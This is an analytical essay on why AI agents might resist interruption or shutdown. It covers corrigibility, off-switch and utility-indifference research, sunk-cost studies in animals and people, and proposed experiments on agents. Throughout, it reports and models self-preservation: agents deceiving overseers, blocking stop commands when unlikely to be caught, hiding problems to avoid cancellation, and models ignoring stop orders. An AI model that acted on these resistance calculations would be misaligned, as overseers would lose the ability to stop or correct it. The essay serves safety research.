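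Restarting doesn't necessarily repair the damage, since an interrupted call may already have gone through and the latest checkpoint may contain a mistake. Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that a recovery system should evaluate both the saved state and the proposed next action, and be able to halt or request a review if it can't justify continuing.

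This supports the argument that some reluctance to stop abruptly is desirable. If a small child presses the stop button in a self-driving car on a motorway, most people would want the car to reach the hard shoulder first. The agent may know about a danger that the person stopping it has overlooked, and a short delay may prevent most of the harm. Wang and colleagues measured a modest version of this benefit. Their monitor sometimes stopped coding agents that would have succeeded. Of those tasks, 18.8 per cent ended in failure when the monitor cut the agents off immediately and passed on their edits, compared with 8.8 per cent when it let the edits settle first.

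But the hazard justifies only a delay long enough to make stopping safe. In the database example, suppose the agent could restore the old database in half an hour. Stopping immediately leaves the company at −30, and stopping after the restoration leaves it at −2, so the half hour is worth 28. Stopping then would still mean a loss of 82 compared with finishing the job, which is worth 80, but that loss is no reason to let the agent carry on to the end.

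The agent can still report the hazard and leave the decision to people. It could tell the user that the company has no working database, that restoring the old one would take half an hour, and that it will stop at once if the user still wants it to. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, takes this approach to pause requests that genuinely come from Anthropic. It describes stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, and says Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. Stopping halfway through a migration is one of the rare harmful cases, but the user can take that into account once they know about it.

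One good reason to prefer reporting is that the agent may be wrong about the danger, or may itself be the malfunction the user is trying to stop. Another is that if users always let an agent continue when stopping would do harm, an agent that wanted to continue would have an incentive to leave dangerous operations unfinished.

Reporting works only if someone receives the warning in time. OpenAI recommends that an agent's primary goal be to shut down gracefully when asked, but says this may not be feasible when the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. For more ordinary work, it suggests that agents prepare a fallback before they begin. An agent arranging a meeting, for example, could prepare a script that tells the two people already invited that the meeting may not take place. Fallbacks become harder to prepare as operations grow more complex, and a sufficiently complicated one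 might need another agent to carry it out.

The agent can often avoid the hazard by planning the work differently. It could build the new database alongside the old one and switch over only after testing it. Stopping at hour 5 would then leave the company with its original database, without the extra loss of 30.

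## When does having something to lose become a reason to resist?

The agent in the ten-hour job would lose 96 if it were terminated at hour 9, but it won't necessarily try to prevent termination, even if it knows about the threat and can influence the decision. If its objective is only the payment minus the costs, it has a reason to avoid the loss, but resisting may not be the best way to do so.

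### What resistance is worth

Suppose an act would reduce the chance of an interruption by q. For an agent that cares only about its task, the act is worth at most q times the loss from interruption. If arguing with the client would cut the chance of termination from 50 to 40 per cent, q is 0.1, so the argument is worth up to 9.6 at hour 9, compared with up to 6 at hour 0. Progress accounts for the additional 3.6, but most of the value at hour 9 comes from the baseline stake.

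In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) derive a similar threshold for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent will try to make its programmers less likely to press the button, for example by deceiving them, if the extra chance of staying on, multiplied by the benefit of staying on, is greater than what it gives up by doing so.

In the next table, there is a 50 per cent chance of an interruption at hour 9, and resisting would cut it to 10 per cent, so q is 0.4.

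| Threatened interruption | Loss | Most that resistance is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour pause | 1 | 0.4 |
| Handover | 3 | 1.2 |
| Restart, nothing saved | 36 | 14.4 |
| Restart, just after a save | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 96 | 38.4 |

Saving is still the better response to a possible restart. Even if resisting had no downsides of its own, it would leave an expected loss of 3.6, compared with 0.2 for a three-minute save.

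Saving doesn't help against termination, but the agent can ask for another hour. If the client will certainly cancel unless asked, and there is a one in four chance that they agree to the request, asking has an expected value of 24. If the client still wants the program but not this agent, the agent can offer to brief a successor, which reduces the loss from 96 to 3. An agent that cared only about its task would still prefer to block the client's stop command if that was more likely to work and had no greater downside.

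### The cost of getting caught

Suppose the client plans to give the agent ten more jobs, each worth 60, and will cancel them all if it discovers that the agent blocked a stop command. The agent then has 600 of later work to lose. If blocking the command would cut the chance of termination from 100 to 50 per cent, blocking it is worth 48 at hour 9, so the agent has reason to do so only if the chance of discovery is below 8 per cent. At hour 0, the limit would have been 5 per cent. The threat wouldn't deter an agent that cared only about the current job.

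An agent caught resisting can also lose its current job. Suppose the client wants only a one-hour pause but will terminate the job if it catches the agent resisting. Avoiding the pause is worth 1. At hour 9 the agent would risk losing 96, so resisting is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 1.0 per cent. At hour 0 it would risk losing 60, and the chance would have to be below about 1.7 per cent. In this case, progress makes the agent more cautious about resisting.

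### When the objective includes following instructions

So far the agent has cared only about the job. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. An agent could likewise prefer to finish a job until the client tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The job would still lose 96 if the agent were terminated at hour 9, but the agent would have no reason to disobey.

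Whether having something to lose becomes a reason to resist depends on how much weight the agent gives to instructions. Suppose it treats disobedience as a loss of 80 and is sure that it could disobey successfully. It would comply at hour 0, when finishing is worth 60, but not at hour 9, when finishing is worth 96. A rule that stop orders always come first would prevent this however much progress the agent had made, whereas a fixed penalty would do so only if it were large enough. Language models usually comply with stop orders, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some carry on and mention nearly finished work.

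An agent that obeys every stop order may still try to avoid receiving one. For instance, it could keep quiet about a problem that would make the client cancel. Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing manipulation would give the agent a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

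### A stop order as information

An agent might also comply because it isn't sure what its objective is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. If the person switches it off, the robot learns that the action was probably a bad idea. It would learn nothing about the person's wishes from being struck by lightning.

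Suppose the agent in the ten-hour job wants to benefit the client. At hour 9, it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that finishing is worth 96 and a 10 per cent chance that the program would damage the client's records, making finishing worth −200. If the agent disables its off-switch and finishes, the expected value is 86.4 − 20 = 66.4. If it leaves the decision to a client who knows which case is true, the client will stop it only in the bad case, and the expected value is 86.4.

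Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right decision, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even when it is almost certain the action is good.

The later a well-informed client orders a stop, the stronger the evidence that something is wrong. A client who cancels a program at hour 0 may think it is worth 30, which is less than the 40 it would cost. A client who cancels at hour 9, knowing that only 4 remains to spend, must think the finished program is worth less than 4. If the client may not know how much work is done, the agent can report its progress and let the client decide again.

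Progress has the opposite effect when people make mistakes. Suppose the client sometimes stops a good job and, equally often, lets a harmful one continue. At hour 0, when finishing is worth 60 in the good case and −236 in the bad one, the agent does better to leave the switch alone if the client's error rate is below 30 per cent. By hour 9, that limit has fallen to 19 per cent, mainly because a mistaken stop would destroy more value.

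Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should not always defer, for example when a toddler is alone in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. An agent may therefore become less willing to defer as it works and learns what its client wants.

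Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of error can make it better for an AI not to ask first. In the example, an AI assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer reflects her real preference. It might not, because the assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying to it or to herself. If the chance of such an error is more than about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking.

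Neth's other criticism is that an agent may not value the information at all. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to learn something, because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that doubts its own future reasoning can also have good reason to avoid information.

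### Paying the agent for what it loses

Another approach is to offset the agent's loss from the interruption. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes adjusting an AI's objective so that it expects to do equally well whether or not a particular event happens, such as someone triggering explosives to destroy it. To make an agent indifferent to an interruption, the amount added to its score must equal what it would lose by being interrupted.

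If the ten-hour job is terminated after w useful hours, the payment is 60 + 4w. Suppose the designer instead chooses a fixed payment of 80.

| Useful hours done | Value of continuing | Effect of termination with a payment of 80 | Agent's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Gains 20 | Seek termination |
| 5 | 80 | No change | None |
| 9 | 96 | Loses 16 | Resist termination |

At hour 0, the agent could collect the payment by misbehaving until the client stopped it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses a similar worry, that an AI designed to want shutdown would manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that the problem isn't so serious. At hour 9, the payment is too small, and the progress made since hour 5 gives the agent a reason to resist.

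Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. The payment must also fall after a setback. If the agent discovers at the halfway point that it still has ten hours of work left, a payment of 80 would make it seek termination, just as it would have at hour 0.

The payment doesn't have to be exact. With a payment of 90 at hour 9, the agent still loses 6 if it is terminated, but it has no reason to prevent termination if doing so costs 6 or more.

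A forum example shows how a payment can account for progress. Bob is driving across London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When she presses it, the system estimates how long each journey would take from his current position in the current traffic, and adjusts his pay to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. However far he has driven, he has no reason to stop Alice from pressing the button or to persuade her to press it.

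But Bob also has no reason to prepare for the change. He wouldn't spend one extra minute on a route that kept him close to both places. Similarly, an agent that received full compensation for a restart would have no reason to give up 0.2 to save its work. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If it were writing software for heavy machinery, it wouldn't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure the machines stop safely on command.

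One remedy would be to compensate the agent only for what it would have lost if it had saved every hour. It would then get no compensation for work lost because it missed a save. But the designer would have to specify every such precaution in advance, including how to stop a half-finished database migration safely.

The compensation can also give an agent an incentive to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If its shutdown button is pressed, it receives the average value of the cases in which the button isn't pressed. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, those cases include only heads, so it can expect 10 instead of 5. Basing the compensation on the agent's prospects at the moment of the press, as in Bob's case, removes this incentive, because after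 tails those prospects are worth nothing.

Some simple learning programs are indifferent to interruption without any extra reward to offset it. *Utility indifference*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, describes a result by Orseau and Armstrong about Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. A Q-learner judges each situation by the best next step available, even if an interruption prevents it from taking that step, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. A related method called SARSA uses the step that was actually taken, so it can learn to avoid them. The result covers only programs that don't reason about or modify themselves.

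### Preferences that ignore length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, an approach that doesn't require anyone to calculate a payment. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent up to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps the agent takes. An agent trained this way would rather spend ten hours finishing a program than ten hours on dead ends, but would have no preference between either of these and being shut down after nine hours.

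Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you valued pistachio and plain mint equally, adding the chips would make you prefer the mint to pistachio. Progress has the same effect as the chips when an agent receives a fixed payment. But no improvement to a longer trajectory, however large, makes Thornley's agent prefer it to a shorter one.

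Real agents can usually change only the probability of a shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences won't give anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. In one example, an agent that wants to make paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down later | Average |
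|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist. Thornley's agent compares the choices within each column and ignores the probabilities. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each column, so it doesn't resist.

In the ten-hour job, suppose resisting reduces the agent's payoff by 2. Resisting then leaves it 2 worse off whether the shutdown comes at hour 9 or after the job is finished. The same comparison applies at hour 0. The agent never weighs the 96 from finishing against the nothing it would get from an early shutdown, so accumulated progress gives it no reason to delay a shutdown.

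The argument works only if resisting shutdown puts the agent at some disadvantage. Thornley thinks it almost always will, and suggests that people could increase that disadvantage by refusing to trade with agents they catch resisting. An agent could still block a shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button because that was the most convenient site.

The proposal also covers only shutdowns. Thornley suggests defining a shutdown by a particular signal, so that a robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. A restart without that signal would then not count as a shutdown. An agent with nine hours of unsaved work would still lose 36 in such a restart, and would have the usual reason to avoid it.

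Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents earned less reward if they kept choosing the same run length. On new grids, they scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability. Agents with ordinary training scored 0. The neutral agents collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the agents with ordinary training.

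A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.97 for neutrality on a multiple-choice version. Cullen and colleagues then gave it the option of influencing a human overseer, which would bring more reward on average but less for any given length of run. The model took this option 91 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 47 per cent with the new training. The drop is large, but under Thornley's theory a neutral agent would never take the option. A model that had learned to choose at random would take it about 50 per cent of the time. The experiments didn't compare agents early and late in a task, so they don't test whether progress matters.

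The main objection is that a longer run is often worth more, and an agent that ignores this will perform worse. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. A neutral agent is no more likely to choose a longer game, however many extra coins it offers.

Thornley acknowledges a related problem. Suppose a neutral agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down early. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely, and working makes it 1 per cent likely. Working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

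That remedy works less well when the useful act itself delays shutdown. Suppose that at hour 9 the agent's session will end in half an hour unless it asks for more time, which takes a few seconds. Most clients would want it to ask, but a neutral agent wouldn't spend even those seconds on extending its run. A developer could train it to value such requests for their own sake, but Thornley's proposal works only if agents don't value acts of resistance for their own sake. The training would therefore have to teach the agent to distinguish welcome requests from attempts to avoid shutdown.

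## How can an observer tell a sunk-cost effect from progress at risk?

In the ten-hour job without saves, the loss from a restart always equals the time the agent has already spent. If the agent objects to a restart much more strongly at hour 9 than at hour 1, the client can't tell whether it is responding to the time spent or to the loss a restart would cause.

To tell the two apart, an observer needs cases in which the work invested changes but usable progress doesn't, or the reverse. Biologists have been looking for such cases since the 1970s, and their difficulties show what an experiment on AI agents would have to control for.

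### Sparrows and wasps

In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers tried to explain when a parent should desert its young. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reduces what the parent can do for others. He argued that animals should avoid wasting what they have already invested. Females usually invest more at the start because eggs are much larger than sperm, so his argument seemed to explain why females so often do most of the caring.

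Dawkins and Carlisle objected in 1976 that governments had used the same reasoning to keep paying for Concorde. A parent should compare what it can expect from staying and from leaving. Boucher stated the correction in 1977: "The past matters only insofar as it has created one's possibilities for the future."

A parent that considers only future benefits may still defend older young more fiercely, since a chick that is almost ready to fly is more likely to survive to adulthood than a new egg. Weatherhead (1979), in *Do Savannah Sparrows Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, therefore compared how the mother and father sparrow defend the same nest. The young are worth as much to the father as to the mother, but the mother has invested more by the time they hatch. If only the future counts, both parents should defend the nest equally.

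An observer visited 20 nests in northern Canada a total of 169 times, kneeling within a metre of the nest and counting the parents' alarm calls. Females called more than males at every stage. Males began to respond consistently at about the time the eggs hatched, when they also began feeding the young. Weatherhead concluded that defence corresponded to past investment.

The timing also fits a forward-looking explanation. At 11 of the 20 nests, the eggs hatched at around the time it became too late to start another clutch, so the males were losing their alternatives just as their investment began to grow. The comparison between the sexes assumes that males and females have similar chances of breeding in later years. Weatherhead thought any difference was too small to explain the results, but the evidence was rough because females were harder to find.

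Weatherhead also suggested that where the weather and a bird's survival are so unpredictable, the bird's past investment may be its most reliable guide to what the nest will yield. The sparrow would then be using that investment as evidence about the future, like Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor.

Digger wasps pose the same problem. A female stocks a burrow with katydids, a kind of bush cricket, as food for her young, and sometimes two females stock the same burrow and fight over it. If one has brought two katydids and the other three, the winner gets all five, so Dawkins and Brockmann expected the two wasps to fight equally hard. Instead, the one that had brought more fought harder.

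Dawkins proposed that a wasp can't assess the whole store and so judges it by what she brought herself. Coleman and Gross gave a different explanation in their reply to Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992), in *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy*. A wasp that brought three katydids has used up more of her time and energy and can collect fewer in future. The burrow is therefore worth more to her compared with what she could still achieve elsewhere, so she should fight harder for it even if she can assess the whole store.

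### Equal broods, unequal futures

Researchers often separated investment from prospects by changing the number of eggs in a nest. Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, describe a typical experiment. Some birds begin with two eggs and others with four. Partway through, the experimenter removes two eggs from each larger clutch, so every bird has two. The experimenter then presents a dummy predator and measures how hard each bird defends its nest. If the birds that started with four defended more, researchers would say they were committing the Concorde fallacy.

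Coleman and Gross reject that conclusion because incubating four eggs uses more of a bird's energy than incubating two. Suppose the bird that started with two eggs has enough energy left to raise six more young, and the bird that started with four has enough to raise only four more. The two eggs now in each nest are then worth a third as much as the first bird's future young, but half as much as the second bird's, so the second bird should take more risks to protect them.

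Sargent and Gross (1985), in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, had already argued that past investment and expected benefits are necessarily confounded if reproducing now reduces a parent's prospects of reproducing later. They proposed an experimental design that would vary the two independently. Removing eggs is not enough for such a design, because it controls the value of the present brood but not the parent's later prospects.

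Jokela and Vuorisalo wanted to judge each activity separately. By their definition, an animal commits the fallacy if it continues a well-defined activity after its cost exceeds its benefit, even if the animal makes up for the mistake later. Coleman and Gross replied that the cost of even a brief activity includes its effect on the rest of the animal's life. That seems right, and it also applies to an agent with a limited budget, so an experimenter testing agents for a sunk-cost effect must give them all the same remaining budget.

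A smaller remaining budget doesn't always favour persistence. Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, consider whether a parent's changed prospects can support Trivers's argument about females and conclude that it remains weak. Caring may wear a parent out and leave it fewer future broods to protect, but it may also make further care harder to provide.

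Coleman and Gross also describe a past cost that has almost no lasting effect. A male fish guarding his young drives off a large predator that might have eaten him. Once the predator has gone, the danger he faced has no effect on his future, although the energy he used does. So he should be no more devoted to his brood than if he had used the same energy chasing off something harmless. If he were, that would be much better evidence of a sunk-cost effect than anything in the egg experiment.

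### The plane that was 90 per cent complete

The same confound appears in one of psychology's best-known demonstrations of the sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling a faster, far more economical plane that radar couldn't detect either. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 per cent of the research funds to finish the plane. In another version, the company hadn't started the project and could use its last $1 million of research funds to develop such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students would have spent the money.

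The students in the first group knew both that the company had spent a lot of money and that the plane was nearly finished. On paper, the companies in both versions faced the same choice of whether to spend about $1 million, but a reader might reasonably doubt that $1 million would buy as good a plane from scratch as it would when added to $9 million or $10 million of earlier work.

Arkes and Blumer anticipated this and repeated the second version with $10 million in place of $1 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. But these students were deciding whether to spend ten times as much as the first group, so their refusal doesn't show that sunk costs explain the difference. A better comparison would be with a company that had been given the 90 per cent complete plane and had to decide whether to spend the last $1 million.

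The students' forecasts have the same problem. Those who read about the nearly finished plane gave it a 41 per cent chance of financial success on average, compared with 34 per cent among those whose company hadn't started. Arkes and Blumer think the sunk cost inflated the higher figure, but the students may also have believed that a nearly finished plane was a better prospect.

Their theatre experiment avoids the confound, because a season ticket is equally useful whatever its price. The first 60 people to ask for one paid the normal $15 or got a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. After excluding six people who had bought as couples, Arkes and Blumer counted the tickets each group used. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. The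 experiment involved only 54 people, and the differences only just passed a lenient (one-tailed) statistical test.

Conlon and Garland (1993) gave people separate information about how much a research project had cost and how complete it was. Completion, rather than cost, seemed to make them willing to invest more. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found strong effects of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. Past spending can even discourage people from investing more. *The critical point*, an article on ending projects, cites 1990 research by Garland and colleagues that found this reverse effect.

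However, an effect of completion isn't necessarily a sensible response to lower remaining costs. People may like finishing things, and would then want to complete a nearly finished plane even if it had no buyers. This preference is forward-looking, but it differs from a concern for how much work remains, so an experiment on AI agents should allow for it.

### Why the survivors look stubborn

In 2018 Sweis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported a sunk-cost effect in mice, rats and humans, using a task that kept the remaining wait the same. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they tested 32 mice and 10 rats. The hungry animals ran round a maze with four "restaurants", each serving a different flavour of food. At each one, the pitch of a tone indicated the length of the wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. An animal that accepted entered a waiting zone and the countdown began. It could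 leave at any time but would lose the offer. Human participants did a similar task on a computer, waiting for short videos to download.

*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) explains the crucial comparison, which is between animals that have the same time left to wait but have already waited different amounts. An animal that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second wait has 10 seconds left, and so does one that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second wait for the same food. A forward-looking animal should be equally likely to stay in both cases, but all three species were more likely to stay when they had already waited longer.

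Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) showed in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that an agent that ignores the time it has spent can produce the same pattern. Their simulated agent's willingness to wait varies from one offer to the next, with a mean of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The agent accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the wait. Its willingness then drifts up or down at random, and the agent quits if its willingness falls below the time remaining.

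An agent like this accepts about 73 per cent of 15-second offers, and when it accepts, its willingness to wait averages 20.3 seconds. It accepts only about 8 per cent of 25-second offers, because its willingness has to be unusually high, and when it does accept, its willingness averages 27.3 seconds. It quits during the wait if its willingness drifts too low, so the waits that continue are increasingly those in which its willingness started high or has risen.

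With 10 seconds left, the agent quits if its willingness is below 10, whichever offer it accepted. But its willingness is likely to be further above 10 when it has already waited 15 seconds than when it has waited only 5, so it quits less often after the longer wait. Ott and colleagues call this attrition bias. In their everyday example, an economist queues for coffee only on days when she wants it enough, so the days when she has already queued for a long time are mostly days when she badly wanted coffee.

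Redish and colleagues, whose group ran the original experiments, replied with their own simulations. When they made the agent accept every offer, attrition bias fell, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong. They also tried 36 combinations of the model's two sources of randomness and found no linear relationship between the sizes of the effect and the attrition bias. They concluded that attrition was neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

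These simulations don't remove the selection. An agent that has to accept every offer can still quit once the wait begins, so the less willing cases drop out a little later. Redish and colleagues also measured attrition only by the agent's initial willingness. Ott and colleagues' explanation also includes later drift, since an agent whose willingness drifts down is more likely to leave. The size of the effect in the new simulations depended mainly on the amount of drift, as we would expect if selection by drift matters.

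Redish and colleagues also object that the model has a sunk-cost effect built in, because the level of willingness at which the agent quits falls by one second for every second it waits. But this level equals the time remaining, so when 10 seconds remain, it is 10 whether the agent has waited 5 seconds or 15. It can't by itself explain a difference between those two cases.

Their evidence from real behaviour is harder to dismiss. When the model matched individual rats' and mice's apparent sensitivity to sunk costs, it got their general tendency to quit wrong. The effect also disappeared in people who had to watch for a subtle change in a button's colour while they waited. Selection alone doesn't obviously explain that, although distraction might change how much people's willingness to wait fluctuates. Time that subjects spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no effect on quitting,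 even though it used up the same limited session. Ott and colleagues think this fits their account, because deciding and waiting probably involve different processes.

The original comparison can't establish a sunk-cost effect, because selection could have produced the result. But the reply gives good reason to think that Ott and colleagues' simple model leaves something out, possibly a sensitivity to sunk costs.

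Ott and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which the remaining wait changes at random while the subject is waiting. A subject that accepted a 25-second offer might suddenly have 8 seconds left, or 20. The original offer would then no longer tie the time already waited to the time remaining. In their simulations, the apparent sunk-cost effect disappeared for an agent that ignored past time and reappeared when they made the agent's willingness to keep waiting rise with every second waited. The method works only if the new offer replaces the old one in the subject's mind.

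Selection can also affect experiments that fix the remaining effort and the odds of success. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked people to invest mental effort in imaginary projects by solving arithmetic problems. Each project had a stated 40, 50 or 60 per cent chance of success, which didn't depend on getting the answer right. Some projects needed only one problem, but others turned out to need a second, and participants could then abandon them. In experiments with 36 and 89 people, participants were more willing to solve a problem for a project if they had already solved one for it than if the project was new, with the same odds and difficulty.

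The first problem didn't make the second any easier, so usable progress doesn't explain the result. But participants reached the second choice only for projects they had accepted at the first, which excluded any project they refused during a brief loss of interest. The analysis accounted for general differences in willingness between people, but not for moment-to-moment changes in one person's willingness. Making everyone solve the first problem would keep those changes from affecting which projects reached the second choice.

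### Three factors for an AI agent

An experiment on an AI agent can avoid these difficulties by separately varying how much the agent has spent, how much usable progress it has, and whether that progress is saved. In the ten-hour job, the agent could have spent 4 or 36 and have one or nine hours of useful work in its folder. It would then face a restart with either all or none of that work saved.

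The table shows the most each agent should give up to avoid a certain restart. The sunk-cost agent has the same reasons to avoid one as the forward-looking agent, but it also treats an interruption as an extra loss equal to a quarter of what it has spent (λ = 0.25 in Kleinberg and colleagues' notation). Restarting from a save takes no extra work.

| Spent | Useful hours in the folder | Forward-looking, unsaved | Forward-looking, saved | Sunk-cost, unsaved | Sunk-cost, saved |
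|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| 36 | 9 | 36 | 0 | 45 | 9 |

A user who watches an agent work without saving usually sees only the first and last rows. Between them, the forward-looking agent's figure rises from 4 to 36 and the sunk-cost agent's from 5 to 45. Both rise ninefold, so the user cannot tell which kind of agent it is.

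The middle rows show the difference between the two agents. A forward-looking agent's response depends on progress only when the work is unsaved, and it never depends on spending alone. The sunk-cost agent gives up more to avoid the restart in the second row than in the first, even though its folder is the same in both. The difference is easiest to see when the work is saved, because the forward-looking agent then has no reason to avoid the restart.

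The observer has to threaten the agent with a restart rather than termination. A forward-looking agent would lose 64 if it were terminated after one useful hour and 96 after nine, and saving the work wouldn't help if nobody was going to resume the job. So an agent that resisted termination more strongly after nine saved hours could still be ignoring sunk costs.

An agent might also show a third pattern, resisting a restart more when it has nine useful hours saved than when it has one, whatever it has spent. Neither reading predicts this. The agent may doubt that the save will work, or it may care about being close to the end, as the people in Garland and Conlon's studies seemed to. An experimenter could check for doubt about the save by letting the agent restore one successfully before the test.

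### Keeping everything else equal

The experimenter should set up these situations and assign agents to them at random. Comparing agents that happen to have worked for one hour with others that have worked for nine would repeat the problem in the waiting experiments. By hour nine, some agents will have given up on jobs that looked hopeless, and users will have stopped others, so the remaining runs will tend to be the promising ones. With software, unlike with animals, the experimenter can copy one saved state into hundreds of new runs and change only the effort already invested.

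Every agent also needs the same information about the future, including the hours of work left, the payment and the remaining budget. Otherwise, an agent that has spent 36 to produce one useful hour might conclude that the job is unusually hard. The logs should be equally long, because old failures left in a model's context can make its later answers worse, so a long log might change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to cost. It is safest to vary only the cost figures.

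The agent needs a permitted way to show how much it wants to avoid the restart. If it obeys every stop order, it will show no resistance in any of the eight situations, and the test won't distinguish the readings. The experimenter could offer to cancel the restart for part of the payment, and vary the price. After nine hours of unsaved work, a forward-looking agent should accept any price below 36. If the work is saved, it should refuse to pay anything. The agent shouldn't be able to save its work during the test, because a three-minute save would cost only 0.2 and remove its reason to pay.

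The experimenter would need to test several kinds of task before drawing a conclusion about the agent in general. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* points out that researchers have rarely tested whether the short stories they use to measure sunk-cost bias all measure the same thing. An agent's behavior might likewise vary by task. It might give something up to protect a program but not a research report, perhaps because of how people write about such work in its training data.

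### Inherited and wasted work

In the third row of the table, the agent did one hour of the work itself and inherited the other eight from someone else. Comparing it with an agent that did all nine hours turns Doody's test into an experiment. If the agent that did all nine hours goes further to protect the same folder, that looks like a sunk-cost effect.

To compare how strongly an agent protects its own work and inherited work, an observer needs inherited work that cost the client nothing. An agent that counts its client's costs as its own may not distinguish between nine hours it worked itself and nine hours the client paid another agent to work, because the client has spent the same amount either way. The inherited work should therefore come from outside, for example as a free download. The agent also needs to know that this work is as good as its own. If it suspects hidden mistakes in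 a stranger's program, it has a sensible reason to resist interruption less.

In the second row, the agent has spent 36 but has done only one useful hour of work. This case requires spending that was completely wasted, which is hard to find. A good example is a billing error that charged 32 for an idle machine, because nobody can recover the money and it produced neither work nor information. Eight hours of failed repairs would be a worse example because they usually teach the agent something.

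An agent with one saved hour of work should be equally willing to accept a restart with or without that bill. If the experimenter keeps the agent's budget and prospects the same, and the agent pays more to avoid the restart when it has the bill, it is honouring sunk costs. If it pays no more, the experimenter can only put an upper limit on the effect. If λ is 0.01, for example, the extra 32 would raise what the agent was willing to pay by only 0.32, which could take a great many runs to detect.

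## Do language-model agents respond to what they have already spent?

Several researchers have looked for a sunk-cost effect in language models, usually by adapting experiments first run on people. In the simplest versions, the model plays a manager who must decide whether to put more money into a struggling project.

### Investment decisions on paper

The best-known task of this kind comes from a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw. Participants chose one of two company divisions to receive research money, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum between the two. People were most inclined to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Organisational researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

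In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave this task and three variations of it to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in 6,500 trials. In the basic version, one division had received $10 million, and five years later the model had another $20 million to divide. In half of that version's 2,000 trials, the model had made the first choice itself, and in the other half it took over from a predecessor.

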